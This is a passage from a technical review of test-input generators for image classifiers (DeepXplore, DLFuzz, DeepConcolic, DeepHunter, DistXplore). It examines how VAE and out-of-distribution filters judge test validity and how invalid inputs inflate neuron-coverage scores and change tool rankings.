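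DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 random test images per dataset, using their developers' published settings. DeepXplore ran once with each of its three constraints (light, occlusion and blackout). DeepConcolic started from a single image and had 12 hours, as in its original evaluation. All three tools targeted neuron coverage.

The filter rejected the following shares of the generated images:

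| Tool and setting | MNIST networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% on all four | higher than light, on average |
| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% on all four | higher than light, on average |
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% on two, under 1% on two | lowest of the three, on average |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% on three, under 1% on one | 9–20% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% on all four | 100% on all four |

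The filter also rejects some untouched images, so these shares should be compared with its rejection rate on those images. That rate is 0.3 per cent on MNIST, so a share under 1 per cent is hardly above it. On SVHN it is 2.4 per cent, about a quarter of DLFuzz's lowest figure of 9 per cent.

### DeepXplore

On MNIST, the filter rejects occlusion inputs more often than blackout inputs because occlusion can put a patch of grey or white pixels where every training digit is black. Blackout only darkens pixels, so it leaves the black background unchanged. Its low rejection rate does not mean its failures are real errors, though, since the filter would also accept an 8 that blackout had turned into a clean 3.

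With the light setting, the filter rejected 94 per cent of the images for the smallest network, LeNet-1, and 63 per cent for LeNet-5, but almost none for LeNet-4 or the 1,300-neuron network. The constraint and the filter were the same each time. Dola and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may depend on whether the search brightened or darkened the images. Brightening turns the black background grey, which greatly lowers the image's score from the filter, whereas darkening leaves the background black. The results would differ in this way if the search mostly brightened images for LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 and mostly darkened them for the other two networks.

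On SVHN, blackout did worse than light on average, though its result on MNIST was nearly perfect. This is probably because house numbers rarely have a black background, and small black squares stand out against a painted wall.

### DLFuzz

The filter rejected 36 to 46 per cent of DLFuzz's images on three of the MNIST networks, a smaller share than for DeepXplore's occlusion setting but a larger one than for blackout. In 2018, DLFuzz's developers looked at 366 of its images and found that none had changed identity. The two results are compatible because DLFuzz also puts faint noise in the black background, where the filter is much stricter than people.

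The lower shares on SVHN support this explanation. Photographs of house numbers contain shadows, textures and blur, so the VAE must allow for more variation in every part of the picture. A little extra noise therefore lowers the score less. The SVHN filter is also weaker in general, as it accepts about 6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

It is unclear why the result on the fourth MNIST network was under 1 per cent. Perhaps DLFuzz needed only very small changes to fool that network. A developer who had tried DLFuzz only on this network would have concluded that it hardly ever produces invalid images.

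Removing the rejected images could widen or narrow DLFuzz's lead over DeepXplore. Suppose DLFuzz reports 100 failures on an MNIST network and DeepXplore reports 25, a ratio of four to one, which is roughly the average in the DLFuzz paper. If the filter rejects 40 per cent of DLFuzz's images, 60 remain. With occlusion, DeepXplore would keep at most two of its 25, and DLFuzz's lead would grow to at least 30 to one. With blackout, DeepXplore would keep nearly all 25, and the lead would shrink to less than two and a half to one.

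### DeepConcolic

The filter rejected every DeepConcolic image on every network. This is the clearest result in the study, but it is based on very few seeds. Each run used only one, so the images within a run are closely related.

Dola and colleagues ran DeepConcolic with global optimisation, which Sun and colleagues use when they measure the size of a change by the number of altered pixels. By this measure, a change can be small even if it turns a black pixel white. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 100 altered pixels when they collected errors, about an eighth of an MNIST image. The filter assigns an extremely low probability to even a few white dots on a black background.

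On MNIST, the filter accepted nearly all of DeepXplore's blackout images and none of DeepConcolic's, although Sun and colleagues describe DeepConcolic's few-pixel images as similar to the blackout ones. Their comparison used CIFAR-10 pictures, which have no uniform background. DeepConcolic, unlike blackout, can brighten pixels, which matters a great deal on MNIST's black background.

The figure of 100 per cent also covers a different kind of output, because DeepConcolic outputs every test it builds for coverage, not only the failures. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with this way of measuring changes, only 0.53 per cent of the MNIST tests for neuron coverage were adversarial examples. So the result mostly shows that DeepConcolic reached its coverage with unfamiliar images, and is weaker evidence of the quality of the few errors it would report.

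### The average of 42 per cent

Across these results, Dola and colleagues report that an average of 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid. They do not explain how they calculated the average. They most likely took a simple mean over the 40 combinations of eight networks and five settings (three settings for DeepXplore and one for each of the other tools).

If each combination counts equally, DeepConcolic's eight results of 100 per cent contribute 20 of the 42 percentage points, and the other 32 combinations average 27.5 per cent. The published ranges are consistent with equal weighting, since they put the MNIST average between about 52 and 55 per cent, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for SVHN. Averaging the three tools' averages would give at least 46 per cent, so that cannot be the method. The figure could still come from a pooled count of all the images, which would give the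 most weight to the tool that produced the most images.

Few of the MNIST results are close to the 42 per cent average. Of the 20 MNIST combinations, nine were above 90 per cent, seven were below 1 per cent and one was 63 per cent. Only DLFuzz's results on the three LeNet networks fell between 36 and 46 per cent. A developer who expects four in ten of a tool's reports to be invalid will therefore usually be wrong, often by a wide margin. The average would also have been quite different if the study had left out DeepConcolic or used only one of DeepXplore's constraints.

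The paper adds that the share ranged from 73 to 100 per cent "in the worst-case". This is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which DLFuzz never exceeded 46 per cent and DeepConcolic was always at 100 per cent.

### Error rates measured on clothes and photographs

The filter's low error rates make these shares look more certain than they are. Dola and colleagues measured the errors on ordinary digits, clothes, and photographs of animals and vehicles. They then applied the filter to digits with noise, patches and missing pieces, which none of the measurements had covered.

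Suppose the filter rejects 40 of 100 noisy digits. If it rejects only 0.3 per cent of legible noisy digits, as it does with untouched ones, almost all of the 40 must be illegible. But if it rejects 40 per cent of legible noisy digits, all 100 could be legible. The test on clothing cannot distinguish between these cases. When human raters later looked at images from DeepXplore and DLFuzz, they accepted many that the filter had rejected.

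Telling digits from clothes is also unusually easy. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) shows that MNIST and FashionMNIST are linearly separable, meaning a single cut-off on a weighted sum of the pixel values can tell them apart. It calls CIFAR-10 and SVHN "trivially separable". A low error rate on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a filter can handle harder cases.

The pairs are easy for a VAE only in one direction. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), a VAE with several layers of compressed variables learned from MNIST and then separated clothes from digits perfectly. Its score was 1.000, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A VAE that had learned from the clothes scored only 0.268 at spotting digits, so it tended to find digits more familiar than the clothes themselves. (A modified score raised this to 0.986.)

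Dola and colleagues knew of this problem and chose their datasets to avoid it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had described it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), where models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models learn low-level statistics of the pictures more than their meaning. MNIST and SVHN were sensible choices for a first study, but results on them do not show whether the filter would work for a CIFAR-10 classifier, one of the most common targets of test generators.

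An experiment by An and Cho is closer to the real task, because its unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. They trained a VAE on nine of the ten MNIST digits and tested whether its score could pick out the missing digit. They measured the probability that a random image of the missing digit scores as less familiar than a random image of the others, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The result was 0.921 when the missing digit was 2, but 0.596 for 7, 0.545 for 9 and only 0.136 for 1. The VAE scored 1s as more familiar than most images of the digits it was trained on, even though its training data contained no 1s. An and Cho attribute this to the 1's single vertical stroke, which the VAE had already learned from digits such as 4, 7 and 9.

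Dola and colleagues based their MNIST filter on An and Cho's design. They trained their VAE on all ten digits, so the failure on 1s does not directly apply to it. But that failure suggests that the filter could also make the opposite mistake and accept a meaningless image made of familiar strokes. For example, it might well accept a vertical line left over from a ruined 4.

Dola and colleagues caution that their findings may depend on the choice of datasets, networks and detectors. When they repeated the check with a second generative filter, PixelCNN++, the shares of inputs judged invalid changed considerably, especially for DLFuzz. Later assessments have found automatic filters less accurate than the 2021 error rates suggested. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested four filters and found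 accuracies between 49 and 77 per cent. Filters that measure distances generally did better than those that rebuild the image, as a VAE does.

One remedy is to train the filter on human judgements of generated images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) does this with active learning, in which a program selects images for a person to label and learns from the answers. The filter combines several measures of how an image differs from its original. It averaged 97 per cent accuracy, well ahead of two earlier methods given the same amount of human effort. Labelling the images does bring back some of the manual work that filters were meant to save.

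## Coverage scores with and without the invalid inputs

Invalid inputs can also inflate a tool's neuron coverage (NC) and k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). To measure this effect, Dola and colleagues used their VAE filter to sort the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic into accepted and rejected ones. They then calculated coverage for the accepted tests, the rejected tests and both together. They call the accepted tests valid, although the filter may have misclassified some of them.

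They set the NC threshold at 0.25 and divided each neuron's range into 100 sections for KMNC. They also used two DeepGauge measures of extreme outputs. Each neuron has two extreme regions, one above the highest output recorded on the training data and one below the lowest. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of these regions that the tests reach, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of the upper regions that they reach.

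### How much coverage comes from rejected tests

Eight networks, three tools and four measures make 96 comparisons. Dola and colleagues report that the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72 per cent of these comparisons. They add that in 25 per cent, the rejected tests raised total coverage by more than 10 per cent, which from their tables must mean percentage points. Counting the results tool by tool gives a less uniform picture:

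| Tool | Rejected tests covered at least as much | Rejected tests added more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 27 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| DLFuzz | 11 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepConcolic | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

The filter accepted none of DeepConcolic's tests, so its results were inevitable. For DLFuzz, six of the 11 cases are ties, five of them at zero, and the rejected tests never added more than 7.3 points. The two headline percentages therefore mostly reflect DeepXplore and DeepConcolic.

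Invalid inputs have a large effect on DeepXplore's coverage. On LeNet-1, the smallest MNIST network, its accepted tests reached a KMNC of 11.3 per cent, its rejected tests reached 58 per cent, and all of them together reached 58.8 per cent. Without the accepted tests, the total would have fallen by less than one point. DeepConcolic had no accepted tests on the same network but reached an NC of 55.8 per cent, level with DeepXplore and above DLFuzz's 50 per cent.

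On MNIST, the accepted tests scored zero or close to zero on NBC and SNAC. This is unsurprising, since both scores rise when a test produces neuron outputs that no training image produced, and the filter rejects images unlike the training data. A tester who tries to maximise NBC is therefore likely to collect inputs that the filter would reject.

### DeepXplore and DLFuzz change places

Removing the rejected tests reverses the ranking of DeepXplore and DLFuzz on all four MNIST networks. Each cell below gives DeepXplore's coverage, then DLFuzz's, in per cent.

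| MNIST network | NC, all tests | NC, accepted only | KMNC, all tests | KMNC, accepted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 38.5 / 50.0 | 58.8 / 56.4 | 11.3 / 49.2 |
| LeNet-4 | 75.0 / 71.6 | 65.5 / 71.6 | 62.4 / 54.2 | 7.1 / 49.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 79.1 / 78.0 | 70.9 / 78.0 | 59.9 / 52.2 | 12.5 / 45.8 |
| 1,300-neuron network | 73.3 / 71.7 | 66.6 / 71.7 | 57.5 / 47.5 | 18.7 / 47.5 |

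DeepXplore leads in all eight comparisons when every test counts, but trails in all of them once the rejected tests are excluded. Its original lead on NC was small. DeepXplore activated 29 of LeNet-1's neurons and DLFuzz activated 26, out of only 52. Without the rejected tests, DeepXplore's total falls to 20 and DLFuzz's stays at 26. DeepXplore's KMNC score falls much more, by between two thirds and nine tenths.

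On SVHN, DLFuzz led DeepXplore on KMNC both with and without the invalid inputs. With all tests included, DLFuzz scored 57.9, 61.3, 60.2 and 43.4 per cent on the four networks, while DeepXplore scored 46.8, 50.1, 48.9 and 41.8. Removing the invalid inputs widened DLFuzz's lead from 2–11 points to 17–24 points.

NC was almost useless for comparing tools on SVHN. On three of the four networks, every tool scored between 44 and 46 per cent, and accepted and rejected tests scored almost the same. DeepConcolic's tests were all rejected, but they scored at most 0.6 percentage points below DLFuzz's on these networks.

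### Does DLFuzz really have the better tests?

The accepted sets differ in size, and larger sets tend to cover more. With 100 sections, each test adds at most one percentage point of KMNC, so DeepXplore's 7.1 per cent on LeNet-4 needs at least eight accepted tests, and DLFuzz's 49.7 per cent needs at least 50. The coverage tables do not include the actual number of accepted tests.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of tests could matter. Suppose each test lands in a random section of every neuron's range. The expected coverage after *n* tests is then

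$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 11 per cent for 12 tests and 49 per cent for 67. These are close to the two tools' scores on LeNet-1, yet in this example each DeepXplore test is exactly as useful as each DLFuzz test. Real outputs cluster, so the true numbers must be higher, but unequal numbers of tests could still explain much of the gap.

Dola and colleagues do print one comparison with equal numbers, and DeepXplore wins it. They took the first 100 accepted and the first 100 rejected tests from each tool on LeNet-1. DeepXplore's accepted tests activated 36 of the 52 neurons, its rejected tests 35, and the two sets together 42. The figures for DLFuzz were 24, 23 and 24. (These cannot come from the same measurement as the main table, where all of DeepXplore's tests together activated only 29 neurons. A different activation threshold might explain this.)

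Comparing full runs suits a developer who has a fixed set of seeds and wants to know what remains at the end. In that comparison, producing few acceptable tests is a real weakness of DeepXplore, and DLFuzz's lead on MNIST is fair. But that lead does not show that DLFuzz explores the network better with each acceptable test, and the equal-sized sample suggests that DeepXplore does.

The reversal also depends on the filter. PixelCNN++, the second filter that Dola and colleagues tried, rejected every DLFuzz test on the MNIST networks but accepted all of DeepXplore's blackout tests. DLFuzz would therefore have no accepted coverage at all on MNIST, and DeepXplore would be back in front. Both filters had F-measures of 0.99 at telling digits from clothes, so that figure gives no reason to prefer one ranking to the other. (Whether people would agree with either filter is a separate matter.)

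The evidence that coverage scores mix valid and invalid inputs is much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking of the tools. With either filter, a large part of the reported coverage on MNIST comes from images that the filter rejects, but which tool loses more coverage depends on the filter.

### Putting the filter inside the search

Filtering after a run wastes the time spent on rejected tests. Dola and colleagues therefore built a version of DeepXplore that uses the VAE during the search. At each step it tries to increase

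$$\text{score}(x) = \text{DeepXplore's score}(x) + \lambda \cdot p(x \mid \mu, \sigma)$$

where *p* is the VAE's estimate of how probable the image is and $\lambda$ sets how much that estimate counts. An image that fools a network but looks unfamiliar to the VAE now scores less than a familiar-looking one that fools it equally well. Whenever the networks disagree about the current image, the program checks the image against the filter's threshold. If the image passes, the program saves it and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it keeps changing the image, for up to 30 steps per seed.

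The plain version in this comparison used the same filter and number of steps (30), but the VAE did not guide its search. Each version started from 200 seeds per dataset, and Dola and colleagues averaged the results of three runs.

| Network | Accepted tests, plain DeepXplore | Accepted tests, VAE-guided |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: LeNet-1 | 1 | 29 |
| MNIST: LeNet-4 | 3 | 54 |
| MNIST: LeNet-5 | 3 | 56 |
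| MNIST: 1,300 neurons | 29 | 52 |
| SVHN: ALL-CNN-A | 12 | 17 |
| SVHN: ALL-CNN-B | 9 | 20 |
| SVHN: ALL-CNN-C | 11 | 21 |
| SVHN: VGG19 | 53 | 83 |

The plain version did poorly on the LeNet networks. On LeNet-1 it ran the filter 1,832 times, each time on an image the networks disagreed about, and saved only one image. An ordinary DeepXplore run would have reported a failure at the first disagreement for each seed, and nearly all of the reported images would have failed the filter.

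Guidance helped less where the plain version already did reasonably well. The number of accepted tests rose about twentyfold across the three LeNet networks, but it less than doubled on the 1,300-neuron network and rose by about two thirds on SVHN. Even the guided version found no acceptable test for most seeds. Its best result was 83 tests from 200 seeds, on VGG19.

Calculating the VAE's gradient takes time, but on most networks the guided version produced enough extra tests to take less time per accepted test. On LeNet-1, it needed 97 minutes for 29 accepted tests, while the plain version needed 104 minutes for one. Dola and colleagues report an average of 1.7 minutes per accepted test with guidance and 4.7 without. The exception was ALL-CNN-A, where the guided version took 5.7 minutes per accepted test and the plain version 5.4.

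The guided version's accepted tests also reached at least as much neuron coverage as the plain version's on all eight networks. However, the guided version always had more tests, which weakens this evidence.

### The same VAE guides and judges

The same VAE guides the search and determines which tests count. Dola and colleagues say that their technique produces only valid inputs, which is true by construction because the program saves an image only if the VAE accepts it. The same is true of the plain version with its filter. The experiment measured how many more images pass a test when the search optimises for that test. Dola and colleagues also tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and kept the best one, which fits the method even more closely to the VAE used to evaluate it.

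The additional accepted images might be clearer digits, which is the aim, or they might have the same shapes as before on a cleaner background, since the MNIST filter severely penalises even a faint haze. In the second case, guidance would mostly be replacing legible digits on grey with legible digits on black. A search that follows the VAE's gradient can also find images to which the VAE wrongly assigns high probability, just as DeepXplore finds images that a classifier mislabels.

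The extra term does not protect the label either, since a 5 that turns into a clean 6 would score well.

An independent check of validity would settle much of this. Dola and colleagues could have run the guided tests through PixelCNN++ or shown a sample to people, but they measured validity only with the VAE. They acknowledge that this part of their study is limited to one VAE and one tool.

The circularity is not a problem in the defensive network that Dola and colleagues outline if the network's filter is this same VAE. The developer then needs to find failures only among the images that the VAE accepts.

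### Does pursuing coverage make images worse?

The split tables show that rejected images add coverage, but not that seeking coverage makes images worse. DeepXplore and DLFuzz seek both coverage and failures, so either aim could make the images worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) separated the two aims by varying how strongly a search favors higher neuron coverage.

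They started with two standard methods for making adversarial examples, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a regulariser, a term that penalises an unwanted property during the search. For CW, the program minimises

$$\alpha \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \|\delta\| + \lambda \sum_l \text{div}(\text{out}_l(x+\delta), U)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image *x*. The first term falls as the prediction of the network *h* moves away from the correct label *y*, and the second keeps the change small. The third, the regulariser, compares the outputs of the neurons in each layer *l* with a perfectly even pattern, *U*, and grows as the outputs become more uneven. Reducing it activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive, which raises NC. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

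Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that choose a steering angle from a driving video. At an activation threshold of 0.2, the regulariser raised neuron coverage (NC) by an average of 17 per cent compared with the original images.

Fewer attacks succeeded as the pressure for coverage increased. With $\lambda$ at zero, the attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images on average, compared with 35 per cent with $\lambda$ at its maximum. Some loss was likely whatever the extra term measured, because that term competes with the attack. But the loss is still a problem for anyone who uses coverage to guide a search for failures. *DeepXplore* had reported a smaller loss of the same kind. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the failures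 credited to high coverage were more likely due to searches designed to find adversarial examples.

The team also calculated 64 correlations between NC and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

### Forty-four results against one

Harel-Canada and colleagues used two scores from research on image generators to test whether coverage made the images less natural. Both scores rely on a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

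The Inception Score is high when the network is confident about the class of each image and the images as a whole fall into many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, here the altered images and the originals. It records the network's internal features for each set, fits a bell curve to them, and measures how far apart the two curves are. For a single feature with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the distance is

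$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

The full version handles many features at once and takes account of how they vary together. A lower FID means more natural images.

There are 64 correlations, one for each combination of four networks, two attacks, four thresholds and two scores. They leave out the four MNIST networks because both scores are meant for natural images, which usually have a foreground and a background. In 44 cases, higher coverage went with images that were less natural. Only one result showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images.

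The counts of 44 and one use different standards. The 44 include every unfavourable correlation, however weak and whether or not it was statistically significant. The one is the only favourable correlation that reached 0.7, the study's cut-off for a strong correlation. Counting by direction alone gives 44 unfavourable correlations and 20 favourable, while counting only strong correlations gives ten unfavourable and one favourable. Both comparisons are unfavourable to coverage, but less so than 44 against one.

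The results also varied by network. The only favourable result was for DenseNet121, a CIFAR-10 network. Under the CW attack, its higher coverage went with a better Inception Score at all four thresholds. For ResNet56, trained on the same images, higher coverage under CW was strongly correlated with a worse score at two thresholds. The paper states that raising NC "invariably" increases FID, but eight of the 32 correlations in its table are in the opposite direction, none of them strong.

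### Naturalness is not validity

A naturalness score such as FID describes a whole set of images, so it cannot give the share that is invalid. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original images. If a tool shifts this feature by 3 in every image, the FID is 9. If it shifts the feature by 5 in half the images and leaves the rest unchanged, the FID is about 9.1. The first set could be 100 grainy but recognisable pictures, and the second could be 50 ruined pictures and 50 perfect ones.

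The scores also measure something different from what a person checks, because a picture can be valid without looking natural, or look natural but no longer show the class of its seed. The Inception Score is also higher when the pictures cover more classes, which makes little sense for frames from a driving video, since they all show roads.

Harel-Canada and colleagues' results therefore make it more likely that coverage-guided search produces invalid images, but they do not show how many. The results also cannot confirm the reversal between DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which occurred only on MNIST.

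The same paper has more direct evidence of invalid inputs. When the team ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest on driving scenes, many of the resulting images were completely white. These images kept their original steering angles as labels, even though no one could tell from them which way to steer.

Another of their experiments shows one way to raise coverage without testing more of a network's behaviour. In one MNIST network, images of the digit 8 tended to activate more neurons than other digits did. The team took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise NC, which rose by about 40 per cent. The network then labelled 45 per cent of the altered images as 8s, so its answers became less varied even though coverage had risen. The search had apparently raised coverage by adding features of an 8 to other digits.

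Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found correlations, not causes. They warn against making NC the goal of a search but do not call it useless, and the experiments support this narrower claim well.

### Later coverage measures

One remedy is to remove unfamiliar inputs before counting. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, proposed a measure that does this and ignores the tested network's neurons altogether. It works in three steps:

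1. A detector discards inputs that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder of a VAE turns each remaining image into a latent vector.
3. The program divides the range of each number in the vector into 20 parts and counts how many three-way combinations of these parts the tests reach.

There are 20 ways to choose three of the six numbers, and each choice has 8,000 combinations, which makes 160,000 before the program removes implausible ones. Each image covers 20 of these combinations, except that discarded images cover none.

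The detector also differs from the 2021 filter in how its threshold is set. For MNIST, the threshold comes from seven kinds of unfamiliar images, including clothes, photographs, other written characters and random noise, so it depends less on any one choice of images. But none of the seven kinds is damaged digits, and a legible digit that the detector wrongly discards still adds nothing to the coverage score.

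*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) still based coverage on neurons but introduced a new formula, NLC, which measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary, and how they vary together, without any thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, showed that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. Ignoring any test that would lower the score prevents this, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in their experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Their review cites earlier findings that higher coverage does not always go with better networks and that coverage-guided methods often find fewer failures than adversarial ones. They still consider coverage worth pursuing, but want researchers to judge new measures by whether they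 help to find real or deliberately planted faults.

A study of language models suggests that coverage mainly detects novelty. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues added two kinds of altered text to a set of ordinary inputs for models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. One kind contained small changes that left the model's answer the same, and the other contained similar changes that made the answer wrong. The texts that caused wrong answers raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than the others.

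Guiding the search by coverage produced more failures. Random changes produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts, guidance by NC produced 1,604, and guidance by NC, NBC and SNAC together produced 2,045. The changes included synonyms and altered tenses, which can change what a sentence means. Some of the additional failures may therefore come from invalid inputs whose original label no longer applies, like a 5 that has become a 6.

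## An out-of-distribution detector applied to DeepHunter-style fuzzing

Xie and colleagues, who developed DeepHunter, report in the abstract of their 2019 conference paper that its mutations produce valid tests that keep the seed's meaning, with "up to a 98% validity ratio". "Up to" means that 98 per cent was the best of several results, but the abstract they supplied for the conference programme omits those words. Neither abstract gives the other results, the number of images or who judged them.

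The ratio also covers all tests, including the many that the network gets right, so it doesn't show what share of the failures are invalid. Suppose a run produces 10,000 tests, of which 98 per cent are valid and 1,000 are failures. If the 200 invalid tests are spread evenly, 20 of the failures are invalid. If all 200 are failures, a fifth of the reported failures are invalid. The actual number is probably between these, because the network is more likely to mislabel a ruined image than an intact one.

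*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a shorter 2019 paper on DeepHunter by Xie, Chen and colleagues, reports failure counts for LeNet-4, one of the MNIST networks. Starting from 500 seeds and running for 2,000 rounds, DeepHunter found 2,096 failures when guided by NC, 1,124 when guided by KMNC and 390 with no guidance. The researchers did not check whether the inputs that caused these failures were valid.

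A person and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could disagree about whether a failure is valid, as an example from DeepHunter's developers shows. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* traces an MNIST 3 through 14 mutations, all of which the network still classifies correctly, to a final image that it misclassifies. In that image, a ring of dots surrounds the digit, roughly in the shape of a rectangle or a zero. The developers present this as an advantage of coverage guidance, because random mutation would rarely produce such an image. A person would probably still see a 3, but an OOD detector could easily reject the image because MNIST digits do not have rings of dots around them.

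### Faulty networks and missing training data

Four of DeepHunter's developers later helped to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on the output of fuzzing. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compared five detectors, then applied the best one to images made with eight mutation operators and six coverage criteria. The study covered 451 experiment configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Some operators and criteria tended to steer the search towards OOD images, and others away from them.

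Berend and colleagues wanted to separate two causes of failure. A network may be poor at its task, or the input may be an outlier that the network cannot handle because its training data included too few similar images. A developer would respond differently to each, perhaps by changing the network in the first case and collecting more data in the second.

Neither cause covers meaningless images. A detector may reject both pure static and a legible 5 on grey paper, even though only the 5 could expose a gap in the training data that is worth filling.

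*DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2020 study for the point that the choice of image transformation directly determines the distribution of the tests. It also links neuron boundary coverage (NBC) to out-of-distribution data, since NBC rewards neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments with DeepHunter are consistent with that link. They ran the tool for 5,000 rounds on each of eight networks, and NBC guidance produced 17 to 89 per cent more failures than KMNC guidance. The additional failures may be exactly the ones that an OOD detector would remove, but they did not test this.

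### What the detector did to NC's lead

In *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) put a detector, Outlier Exposure, inside the fuzzing loop and reported the counts with and without it. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier with extra images that belong to none of its classes. The classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images, ideally 10 per cent each in a ten-class network. An image that later gets similarly even probabilities is probably out of distribution.

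Berend chose Outlier Exposure with the usual test, which measures how well a detector distinguishes one dataset from another. The datasets cited include pictures of clothes and handwritten characters from other alphabets. As with Dola and colleagues' VAE filter, good results on this test do not show how accurate the detector is on blurred or rotated digits.

The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on familiar data, which Berend takes from the training set, so about 1 per cent of the training images are classified as OOD. The rate could be higher on new but ordinary images, because networks often make less confident predictions on images they were not trained on.

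The experiment used LeNet-5 for MNIST and DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10. The fuzzer applied eight common operators to seeds from the training set. With the detector on, a correctly classified image went back into the seed pool only if it raised coverage and the detector classified it as in-distribution. The detector also separated the failures relevant to the network's task from the irrelevant ones.

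| Dataset and network's answer | NC, detector off | NC, detector on | KMNC, detector off | KMNC, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong | 24,646 | 10,983 | 3,656 | 3,299 |
| CIFAR-10, correct | 1,113 | 425 | 59,255 | 58,932 |
| MNIST, wrong | 12,332 | 10,757 | 2,395 | 2,210 |
| MNIST, correct | 999 | 208 | 16,370 | 16,413 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector reduced the number of failures by 55 per cent under NC but by only 10 per cent under KMNC. NC found 6.7 times as many failures as KMNC without the detector and 3.3 times as many with it. On MNIST, the reductions were 13 and 8 per cent, so the ratio fell only from 5.1 to 4.9.

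NC therefore stays ahead on both datasets, unlike DeepXplore, which lost its coverage lead over DLFuzz on MNIST when Dola and colleagues applied their filter. But if the detector correctly identifies irrelevant images, a developer comparing the two criteria on CIFAR-10 without it would have overestimated NC's advantage by a factor of two.

Berend treats the percentages as the share of tests that the detector rejected. That can't be exactly right, because KMNC produced 43 more correctly classified MNIST images with the detector on, and removing images from a fixed set can't make it larger. The two settings were probably separate runs. Once the detector keeps an image out of the seed pool, the fuzzer mutates other images instead and ends up with a different set of tests. Berend also gives only one count per setting, so a small difference, such as the 185 fewer failures under KMNC on MNIST,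 could be partly due to chance.

Berend attributes the larger drops under NC to KMNC's finer measurement of neuron activity. The range each measure covers may be just as important, because an output beyond the training range can raise NC but not KMNC.

NC's large lead may be a product of the set-up, since NC produced the fewest failures of six criteria in the 2018 DeepHunter experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking criteria by failure counts, even before considering whether the inputs are valid.

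The table's figures for correctly classified images raise the most doubt about using the detector as a validity check. Under NC on MNIST, the number of these images fell by 79 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the failures. The network had given them the same label as their seeds, which suggests that many were still recognisable digits. Some of the drop may come from the changed seed pool, but the detector seems to have rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

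*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes a related argument about runtime monitors, programs that try to discard a network's wrong answers while it is in use. It reports that a monitor can be very good at spotting OOD inputs and still give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection failed to identify the best one for catching errors.

Retraining results give some support for sorting failures by distribution. In Berend's experiment, retraining a network on failures that the detector accepted improved its accuracy on later tests by 10 per cent more than retraining on unsorted failures. Berend and colleagues had earlier reported an advantage of up to 21.5 per cent.

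### Failures on unfamiliar but legible images

Wang and colleagues object to treating OOD images as invalid. A training set is only a sample of the images a network may receive, so many valid images will be unlike those in it. For example, people write digits in ways that MNIST does not contain. A deployed network will have to classify some of these digits, and it is more likely to get them wrong. A generator that stays close to the training data avoids the images on which testing is most needed.

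They illustrate this with pairs of images from MNIST, SVHN and FashionMNIST. In each pair, the altered image still shows what the original showed, but the VAE filter of Dola and colleagues classifies it as invalid. One of the authors, Xiaofei Xie, had also worked on DeepHunter and on the 2020 study that called for more attention to distribution.

Their tool, DistXplore, deliberately moves images away from the training distribution of their own class. It works on sets of 100 images. To test whether a network confuses 5s with 6s, it takes 100 images of 5s and mutates them until the network's outputs for the whole set resemble its outputs for real 6s. The measure of resemblance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

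$$MMD(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)$$

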